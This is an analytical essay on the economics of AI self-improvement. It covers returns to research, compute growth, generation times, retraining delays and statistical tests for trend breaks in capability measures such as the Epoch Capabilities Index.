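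If the best algorithms help mainly at large scale, much of what looks like steady discovery may have come from growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each word. They assume this design is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size. But if a company keeps using it in larger and larger models and compares them with LSTMs, an older design, efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year, although nobody has discovered anything new. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute could slow both the discovery of better algorithms and the gains from using them.

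That conclusion is weaker for a company that already has a lot of compute. A company with 2023's chips that was still using LSTMs could have become hundreds of times more efficient by switching to transformers, without buying more chips. Scale-dependent algorithms are a problem for the software loop if researchers can find them only at ever larger scales, but the transformer was already well ahead in small tests.

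The study has other limits. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 350 comes from a long extrapolation. They did no experiments on better data and left out everything after 2023, including reasoning models. Progress at a fixed, fairly low level of capability has been substantial. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

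### How fast computing capacity is growing

In practice, compute has been growing. Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will gradually slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

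Sales grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI, which published both estimates, found some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The compute used to train notable models has grown faster than total computing capacity, at about 4.3-fold a year since 2010 according to Our World in Data. If that continued while total capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the number of such training runs that would fit on the world's chips would fall by about 23% a year. If capacity grew only 2.5-fold, it would fall by about 42% a year.

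AI labour is also becoming more abundant relative to compute. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, even if the models had not improved. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, much of that extra labour will be wasted.

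### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

The trade-off between labour and compute is also behind Cotra's estimate that doubling Anthropic's pace would take a labour uplift of about 10.

Because effective compute also depends on training compute, which keeps growing at its old rate in this calculation, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms previously supplied a share s of the growth, their pace has to rise by a factor of

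$$m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a share between two-thirds and a half. If algorithms have dominated recent progress, as Kaplan says, the factor would be closer to 2. It would be above 3 if training compute had contributed more than algorithms, as an earlier study of language models found. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

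Cotra assumes an elasticity of 1 and equal weights for labour and experiment compute. The labour uplift must then be the square of m, or between 4 and 9. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption about labour and compute | Uplift needed if m is 2 | Uplift needed if m is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 1, labour's weight two-thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Elasticity 1, equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
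| Elasticity 1, labour's weight one-third | 8 | 27 |
| Elasticity 0.71, equal weights | 5.2 | 22 |
| Elasticity 0.5, equal weights | impossible | impossible |

The last row gives some evidence about the elasticity. If AI labour really has doubled Anthropic's pace, labour must substitute for compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, unless AI has also allowed more research from the same compute, which it may well have. If faster code written by AI lets each chip run twice as many experiments, the uplift needed in Cotra's version falls by half.

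Finally, Cotra raises the estimate of the necessary uplift from about 6 to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The size of this adjustment depends on β. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year but has improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is then about 2.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been. This makes further improvements harder to find, which raises the necessary uplift to about 10 if β is 0.3 and to about 17 if β is 0.6.

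Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that it fits surprisingly well with the roughly 12-fold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff. The agreement is weak evidence for either number, because reasonable changes to the assumptions can put the calculated uplift anywhere from about 3-fold to well over 20-fold.

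## Diminishing returns to AI research

In the third step of the feedback loop, research results become better models. This adds research labour whether developers use the gains to cut costs or to make models more capable. Eth and Davidson note in their Forethought report that OpenAI mostly used its gains to cut costs when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and to build a more capable model when it moved to GPT-4.

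A gain in training efficiency doesn't always increase AI research labour by the same factor. Suppose researchers shrink a network to a tenth of its size without making it worse. Running it takes a tenth of the computing power, but training it takes only a hundredth, because a smaller network also needs less training data. Training efficiency has risen 100-fold, but the same computing power can run only ten times as many AI researchers. Some other improvements, such as storing the network's numbers less precisely, mainly reduce the computing power needed to run a model. Eth and Davidson expect training and running efficiency to grow at similar rates overall. In OpenAI's data on image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

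The larger problem for the loop is that each doubling of efficiency tends to take more research than the one before.

### The record in other industries

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that steady progress took more and more researchers in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

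Across the American economy, research input grew by about 5.2% a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity grew by 1.4%. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an r of about 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' method gives 0.32. At 0.32, total research has to grow almost ninefold for productivity to double. If AI research had the same r, automating it could not produce a self-sustaining acceleration.

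But ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. Improving chips takes many more researchers than it used to, yet chips have improved so quickly that Davidson put r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history, and at about 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022. Forethought notes that both figures may be too high, because they include gains that came from factory experience and mass production rather than from research. Returns to research diminish in almost every field, but at very different rates.

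The estimate for the whole economy is also weakly supported. Erdil and colleagues found that research input and productivity had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data provided only about as much information as three independent observations for distinguishing λ from β. They could not rule out that research, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. That measure divides spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, and college graduates in 1949 were a very different group from those in 2014.

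### How to estimate r

Researchers can roughly estimate r for software too, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same years. If a field's research input doubles every two years and its efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41. If the field has used 100 researcher-years so far, the next doubling takes 41 more, the one after that 59, and the third 83. Each doubling takes 41% more work than the one before. But if AI does the work and its labour doubles whenever efficiency does, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before.

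With an r of 0.5, the next three doublings would take 300, 1,200 and 4,800 researcher-years. The work quadruples each time while the labour only doubles, so every doubling takes twice as long as the last. (Both examples assume that researchers never get in one another's way.)

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. For chess, they measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on Stockfish, a leading chess program. For the other four, they counted the people who had published papers on each subject.

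| Software | Growth in efficiency | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 55% a year, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

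SAT solvers check whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. Neither usually relies on neural networks. The reinforcement learning figures measure how much practice an AI needs, which is related to how much compute it needs but not the same.

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That range depends on a rough estimate of the growth rate, which Erdil and colleagues inferred from another team's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware, and from the usual assumption that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

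Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's progress. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full analysis. Division is reliable when both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth, but it can be badly wrong when they haven't and λ is small.

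Erdil and colleagues had only one growth rate for each of the other four kinds of software, so their estimates are fairly close to what division gives. An error as large as the one for chess would lower r for computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.5.

### Adjusting the estimates for AI

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision because it is closer to today's AI models than the other kinds of software are. They then raise their estimate.

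Eth and Davidson's first reason is that the data covers only training algorithms. Companies also improve models through fine-tuning, better prompts and the software around them. Anthropic has informally estimated that these methods were equivalent to tripling training compute every year, about the same as the 2.8-fold gain from better training algorithms. The two gains multiply, so efficiency doubles about twice as often, and r could be up to twice as high. The second reason is that efficiency measures mostly miss new abilities, which have done more to make AI useful than more efficient versions of old ones. Eth and Davidson think this could plausibly double r again.

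These adjustments give a best guess of 1–4, which is halved to 0.5–2 for fixed computing power. The geometric mean of that lower range is 1, the threshold.

Both upward adjustments are rough. The first is too large if work on fine-tuning and surrounding software has attracted new people faster than the rest of the field. The second may count some gains twice, because a company can use a more efficient training method to build a cheaper model or a better one, but can't use the whole gain for both. Without either adjustment, halving the estimate for computer vision would leave an r of about 0.7. The case for an r above 1 with fixed compute therefore depends largely on judgment.

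Eth and Davidson also looked at algorithms in general, where the median improvement was 28% a year for problems with large datasets. The American programming workforce grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of around 4. They advise being especially cautious about this figure. Nearly half of the algorithm types had barely improved, so a slightly different sample could have put the median near zero.

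### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Nobody has a good count of the research that went into AI algorithms. The count depends on where a field begins and ends, especially if the field is new. Suppose 10 people worked on a technique at first and 1,000 do now, while the wider field grew from 10,000 people to 20,000. If the technique became 16 times as efficient, r is 0.6 counting only the people who worked on it and 4 counting the whole field. The broader count is defensible too, because ideas from the wider field may have helped.

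Efficiency is also hard to measure, and two reasonable measurements of the same field can put r on opposite sides of the threshold. The estimate of r for computer vision assumes that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI's analysis of image recognition found a doubling time of 16 months between 2012 and 2019. If research input grew at the rate Erdil and colleagues assumed, OpenAI's figure would lower r from about 1.4 to 0.8.

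Growth in compute makes the estimates harder to interpret, because compute and the number of researchers were growing at the same time. Suppose that each year a company's staff doubles, its experiment compute grows 3.3-fold and its algorithmic efficiency triples. Counting only staff gives an r of 1.6, but counting staff and compute equally gives about 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues include both inputs, assume that each roughly triples every year, and get an r of 1. Algorithms that help most at large scale add to the problem. Davidson thinks they have little effect on the case for an intelligence explosion if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

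Research produces progress, but rapid progress may also attract researchers, because people move into fields that look promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two effects in the chess data and did not find one. Failing to separate them could make the estimate of r too high or too low.

Better statistical methods can't fix most of these problems. AI companies could help more by publishing how many researchers they employ, how much compute each model used, and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

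### How fast algorithms are improving

Estimates of the current pace vary widely. The 700-fold gain since 2019 at GPT-2's level averages about 2.5-fold a year, and an earlier study of language models found a gain of roughly threefold a year for pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also list two later estimates for the whole development process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a software gain of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They combined the trend in model capabilities with data on training compute to separate the improvement due to better software from that due to extra compute. Software here includes training data, which may account for much of the gain.

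This method requires knowing how much compute each model used, which companies rarely publish. According to Kaplan, public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If these overestimates have grown over time, outsiders have credited compute with gains that came from algorithms.

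Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains deserves more weight than most outside estimates, at least for Anthropic, because he can see the real figures. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because a company can train its models with modest amounts of compute after using far more on the experiments that made this possible.

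Rapid progress does not necessarily mean a high r, because research input may also be growing rapidly. The table shows the r that results from simply dividing the rate of progress by the growth rate of research input, for different combinations of the two.

| Growth in efficiency per year | r if research input doubles every year | r if it triples | r if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
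| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so the first two columns are the most natural choice for that period. Those columns may already be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI now supplies much of the research labour, total input could be growing far faster than the number of employees. If input grew more than tenfold a year, r would be below 1 even if efficiency rose tenfold a year.

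### Ceilings

A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different algorithms. Once researchers have found the best of these, more research achieves nothing, and r is zero.

Nobody knows how far away that limit is, but a comparison with the human brain suggests there is room for improvement. Forethought uses an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations by age 30. An AI model trained with 10²⁶ operations uses 100 times as many. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore allow at least a 100-fold gain, which would take about two and a half years at a rate of sixfold a year.

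This comparison is very rough. Estimates of the brain's computing power could be far off, and the calculation leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began. But there is no reason to think the brain is the best possible learner. Eth and Davidson also expect the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research to use much more training compute than a brain does, which would leave more room for savings.

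Some parts of AI development have much less room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a network on a chip. If this code already achieves 50% of the highest possible efficiency, further work can at most double its efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that training settings have always been close to optimal, except for the balance between model size and data, which researchers corrected in 2022. If so, adjusting them further would help little.

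As with Amdahl's law, a part of training that does not improve can limit gains in the whole. If two necessary parts each take half of the compute, improving only one can at most halve the total compute. Progress would surge and then stall until researchers improved the other part.

Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to help more with some parts of AI research than with others. It should help most where improvements are easy to check, as with code that makes models run faster. It may help less with designing neural networks, where checking an idea properly can take a large training run.

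A ceiling turns an accelerating curve into an S-curve. A simple way to add one to the growth equation, with AI doing all the research on fixed compute, is to multiply the growth rate by the share of possible efficiency that remains:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{\lambda-\beta}\left(1-\frac{A}{M}\right)$$

Here M is the ceiling and k is a constant. While A is far below M, the last factor is close to 1, and the curve looks the same as one without a ceiling. If λ is above β, the growth rate rises until

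$$\frac{A}{M} = \frac{\lambda-\beta}{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

and then falls. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.2, this turning point comes at 29% of the ceiling. With β at 0.5, it comes at only 9%, so a weak acceleration starts to fade about three and a half doublings before the limit. Someone watching the early part of the curve could not tell how high the ceiling was.

The ideas might also run out gradually, long before any hard limit. If r started at 1.2 and fell by 10% with every doubling of efficiency, it would drop below 1 after two doublings. If it started at 3, that would take eleven doublings, or about a 2,000-fold rise in efficiency. Eth and Davidson infer that an intelligence explosion is more likely if AI automates research soon, because r will have had less time to fall.

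Progress could stay fast for a while even after r drops below 1. In one example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet AI software still improves about 30-fold in slightly less than a year.

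## How long one cycle of improvement takes

The growth equation assumes instant feedback, so a better algorithm adds research labour the moment somebody finds it. In practice, a company first has to train a new model with the algorithm, test the model and put it to work on research. If a researcher finds a better training method in January, and the company trains a model with it from February to April and tests the model in May, the discovery adds no labour until June. Ord calls the length of one full cycle the "generation time", by analogy with the average age at which people have children, and argues that it largely determines how extreme an acceleration can become.

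### Why a delay removes the asymptote

Delayed feedback grows in steps. Ord's everyday example is a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, the sound would take about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume would rise like a staircase. In AI research each step can last months. If f(A) is the improvement that one turn of the loop adds, then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

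Suppose f(A) is A², which is very strong feedback. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. With six-month cycles, that takes two and a half years. A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any date and each one adds a finite amount. If feedback is instant, so that dA/dt = A² with time measured in cycles, A reaches infinity after six months. In the version with steps, A has only doubled by then.

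The same argument applies if the cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. A vertical asymptote requires cycle lengths that shrink towards zero. If the first cycle takes six months and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into twelve months. The tenth would take less than nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds.

Even if the length of each cycle shrinks towards zero, infinitely many cycles may not fit into a finite time. For example, if the nth cycle took 6/n months, the first four would take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, and more than 12,000 would fit into the first five years. But the total time would still grow without limit as more cycles were added.

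Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the cycle lengths add up to a finite total and A grows without bound over the cycles. The size of each improvement hardly matters. If each cycle takes half as long as the one before, A still reaches infinity within twelve months even when the nth cycle adds only 1/n.

Doubling times can therefore be misleading about how long a cycle takes. In the A² example, the doubling time falls from six months to about half a month within five cycles, even though every cycle still takes six months.

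Li, Gao and colleagues (*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026) reach the same result by adding a fixed delay to Jones's equation, so that research labour depends on the value of A some months earlier. They prove that any such delay removes the asymptote, however large r is. With an r of about 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. A thousandfold gain would then become a millionfold gain 6.4 months later, and a trillionfold gain 6.4 months after that.

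The delay makes a large difference long before A gets near infinity. With the same r and an initial growth rate that would double efficiency every four and a half months, A reaches infinity after about 17 months if there is no delay. Solving the equation with a three-month delay puts A at only about ten times its starting level by then. But Li and colleagues point out that their proof does not cover a loop that also has some instant feedback.

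### The test for an asymptote

Even with instant feedback, growth can be faster than exponential and never reach an asymptote. Ord shows this by writing the growth equation in a more general form, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the date at which A reaches infinity:

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

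If the integral is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote at t*. If it is infinite, A stays finite at every date.

| Speed of improvement, f(A) | Value of the integral | How A grows |
|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | exponentially |
| A log A | infinite | doubly exponentially |
| A (log A)² | finite | like e^(1/(t* − t)), up to an asymptote |
| A^1.1 | finite | like 1/(t* − t)^10, up to an asymptote |

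In the A log A case, the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far. The doubling times therefore shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, like the cycles of 6, 3 and 2 months. Their sum has no limit. Doubly exponential growth means that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 2 and its logarithm doubles every year, A will be 4 after one year, then 16, 256 and 65,536 in the following years, and about 4 billion after the fifth.

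The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought a growth rate proportional to A log A was more plausible than one proportional to a power of A above 1, because A would not reach infinity in a finite time. Growth would still be faster than exponential. Ord considers this intermediate kind of growth a narrow possibility when feedback is instant, since slightly stronger diminishing returns would rule it out. When each cycle of improvement takes time, strong feedback normally produces this kind of growth.

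Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that an asymptote is coming. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, the measure would eventually outgrow any exponential but would still be finite at every date.

An asymptote can also come from the choice of measure. A machine's average time between failures becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is similar. It could in principle become infinite while AI still lacked abilities the tasks do not test, such as continual learning or creativity. But switching between A and its logarithm cannot create or remove an asymptote, though it can change whether growth looks faster than exponential.

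### How an acceleration would end

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time per cycle can fall arbitrarily close to zero. He expects a minimum cycle time to end the acceleration, possibly well before AI reaches any limit on its abilities. On this view, human researchers set the pace at first, and growth is exponential. As AI takes over the work, the cycles shorten and the growth rate climbs. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, the remaining room for improvement runs out and growth levels off.

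For example, suppose every cycle doubles A, the first takes six months, and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. If cycles could keep getting shorter without limit, A would reach infinity after five years. If no cycle can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after 17 cycles, or a little over four years, when A has grown about 130,000-fold. From then on A doubles every month, which is about 4,100-fold a year. Five years after the start, it has grown about 130 million-fold.

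If each cycle added a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed proportion, the curve would eventually become a straight line. The curve could also flatten early, for example because the training data lacks information that some skills require.

None of this makes the process safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

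### What sets the generation time today

A cycle of AI improvement can take seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software around itself, or decades, as when the goal is a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. For new AI models, Chan and colleagues write that training runs appear to be the most significant delay, since they can take three months or more.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training runs for leading language models had lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop by around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical. A company that starts later can use cheaper chips and better algorithms, so it may overtake one that started earlier.

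But training is only part of the cycle. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) puts the gap between a company's frontier releases at one to two years, several times as long as a training run. Researchers need much of the remaining time to run experiments and decide what to put in the next model, though some of this work overlaps with training.

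Companies also have to test the models they train. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, warns that the cost of validating new systems may rise, and that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one quicker to develop. A test of whether a model can work unsupervised for a week may itself take a week. If training takes 90 days and testing takes 30, making training ten times as fast cuts the total only from 120 days to 39.

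Once a model has passed its tests, a company can start using it for research almost immediately. Governments could deliberately lengthen the cycle by requiring independent evaluations before a company uses a new model internally, as Chan and colleagues suggest they consider doing.

### Why release dates are a poor guide

Outsiders cannot observe generation times, so some people look at how often companies release models. The business professor Ethan Mollick suggested in June 2026 that labs with even weak self-improvement should release models faster and faster, and thought only Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing so. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked the dates and found that two labs were speeding up and three were not.

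Releases per month across all the major labs showed no clear trend after November 2025. The best score on a widely used capability index took a large step up roughly every three and a half months. Because those steps came from several companies, the gap between them is weak evidence of how long any one company takes to build a new generation, and it is not comparable with Davidson's figure of one to two years, which was for a single company.

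A company can also release models more often without completing the loop any faster. If two teams each need six months to build a model and start three months apart, the company releases a model every three months, but each team still takes six months to turn its ideas into a working model. Between these releases, the company can put out smaller versions of a model, or versions with extra reinforcement learning on the same pretrained network. Release dates can also make the loop look slower than it is, because a company may use a model for its own research long before it sells access.

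More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose AI capability rises steadily inside a company that releases its best model once a year. The public record is six months behind on average. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a month, and the record gains an extra five and a half months of progress during the switch. In one version of its analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* deals with this by drawing a straight line between record-setting releases instead of holding the best score flat until the next one.

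Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These reports would be far more informative than release dates, but companies would need a common rule for when a cycle starts. A new idea may take months to reach a training run, so a company that counts from the start of training would report a much shorter cycle than one that counts from the idea.

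### Whether training runs can get shorter

Critics argue that an intelligence explosion cannot happen quickly if each new generation of AI takes months to train. Eth and Davidson reply in their Forethought report that a company can use better algorithms to finish training sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could cut each training run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

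Eth and Davidson expect companies to choose shorter training runs as progress speeds up, because models from long runs would be outdated by the time they were ready. If efficiency were doubling every two weeks, a model that took three months to train would end up about 90 times less efficient than the newest methods would allow.

Davidson's separate report estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. In its central case, it assumes that without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to a λ − β of 0.2 in the growth equation. With retraining, doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires training to take half as long, which requires one more doubling of efficiency and raises the total to six. In a more explosive case, the total rises from one to two. Retraining always weakens the acceleration in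 this calculation but never turns it into a slowdown. The calculation assumes that companies can spread training over enough chips at once, and Forethought says that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they cannot.

Davidson also built a simple simulation that starts when AI has just automated all AI research. The table shows how many months the simulated software takes to reach infinity. Lower rows also start from a faster initial pace.

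| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, a much bigger effect than going from five doublings to six. The simulation assumes that automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. The earlier calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their runs as research sped up. The delay therefore depends partly on how gradually AI takes over from people, because a sudden handover would give companies less time to adapt their training.

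Ord objects that training times would eventually reach a limit. This rules out the infinities in the table, but the limit may not matter much in practice. If companies use one in every six doublings of efficiency to shorten training runs, a millionfold gain in efficiency, or about 20 doublings, makes the runs only about ten times shorter. A 100-day run would then take ten days, which does not seem impossible. Software could stop improving before training runs reached their minimum length. Testing and experiments look like harder obstacles, because better training algorithms do not automatically make them faster.

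### Improvements that skip retraining

Better prompts, better tools and brief fine-tuning can improve an existing model without training a new one. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often improved performance in a particular area as much as training with five times the compute, and occasionally as much as training with 100 times the compute. More efficient code for running a model also helps immediately.

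These improvements form a much faster loop, but Ord doubts that it could keep accelerating on its own. An agent that repeatedly redesigns the software around itself may improve somewhat, but the gains should soon run out if the model inside stays the same. That seems likely for changes to prompts and tools, but it is less clear for repeated fine-tuning, which changes the model itself and can teach it new skills.

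Eth and Davidson also say that AI researchers might move to a kind of AI that needs little or no training, though they do not know what it would look like. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much any of these workarounds can help, and there is no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as training would hold back progress.

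## How smooth the record of AI progress is

If AI were already speeding up its own development, public measures of what models can do should show it. For years those measures rose steadily. METR originally found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (recounted in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The trend runs from GPT-2, which could manage tasks that take a person about two seconds, to GPT-5 near the end, which could manage tasks that take two to four hours. Companies changed how they trained models several times in between, but none of those changes produced a jump equal to several years of progress.

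### The case for continuity

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been even steadier in recent years. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. In an update two years later, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen along a straight line since then, by 14 points a year. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and all were within about 2.2 points of the line, which is less than two months of progress. Epoch AI fitted the line to these same models, so they were bound to be fairly close to it, but the trend could still have curved. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

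Over roughly the same period, Claude went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's code to more than 80% of it. The pace of this index therefore barely changed while companies greatly changed how they do research.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) explains why some forecasters had expected a jump in 2025. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and finishing training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, so time horizons could plausibly have reached eight hours by August. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

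The history of other technologies also suggests that large jumps are rare. In a study finished in 2020, AI Impacts examined nearly 40 measures of technological progress, such as the size of ships and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers estimated how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach it, and they called a jump large if the answer was more than a hundred years. Ten events clearly met that standard on at least one measure, and 53 others produced smaller or less certain jumps.

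The ten cases include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it. Some replaced one physical principle with another, as when the cable took over from ships carrying letters. Others came from a decision to build on an unusual scale. The study can't provide a reliable estimate of how often jumps occur in technology generally, because the researchers looked for cases where people already suspected one.

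AI Impacts also checked some records of progress in AI. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and turned the field towards deep learning, put accuracy less than ten years ahead of its previous trend. The largest jump in computer chess between 1984 and 2018 equalled about four years of progress at the previous rate. New methods can therefore transform a field without producing a discontinuity as large as the telegraph's.

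### How to find a break in a trend

A trend can change its slope without jumping. To look for such a change, Epoch AI took ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, a method called piecewise regression:

$$\text{ECI}(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t-\tau)$$

Here τ is the date of the breakpoint. The last term is zero before τ, so the index rises by b points a year until then and by b + c afterwards. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for τ, found the values of a, b and c that best fit the data for each, and kept the date with the smallest total squared error. On that date, 8 April 2024, the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

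Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, because they have more parameters. Statisticians therefore use scores that penalise each extra parameter. Epoch AI used two such scores, and the evidence favoured a break by about six to one on the stricter score and about thirteen to one on the other. That is good evidence from 17 data points, though far from overwhelming.

Epoch AI measured the uncertainty by drawing a new set of models at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and fitting the lines again. It did this 2,000 times, and the two-line version fit better in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the score. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and estimates of when it began ranged from March 2023 to August 2024.

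This whole range falls before the first reasoning models, but they could still be the cause, because the method forces the two lines to meet and this can put the breakpoint too early. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain in September 2024 and then improved faster, lines that have to meet could not show the sudden gain, so the steeper line would have to start sooner to reach the higher scores. Epoch AI's later analysis, which fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, illustrates the effect. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the other, equal to almost nine months of progress at the older rate. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out.

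Epoch AI's first analysis also left open whether the trend had a break at all. A curve that steepens gradually can look like two straight lines, and Epoch AI had not yet tested whether such a curve fit the data.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve. In the table, y is a model's score, t is time, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

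| Curve | Formula | How the pace changes |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | not at all |
| Two separate lines | one for reasoning models, one for the rest | a jump, then a new constant pace |
| Line with at most one bend | as in the formula above | once, without a jump |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
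| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
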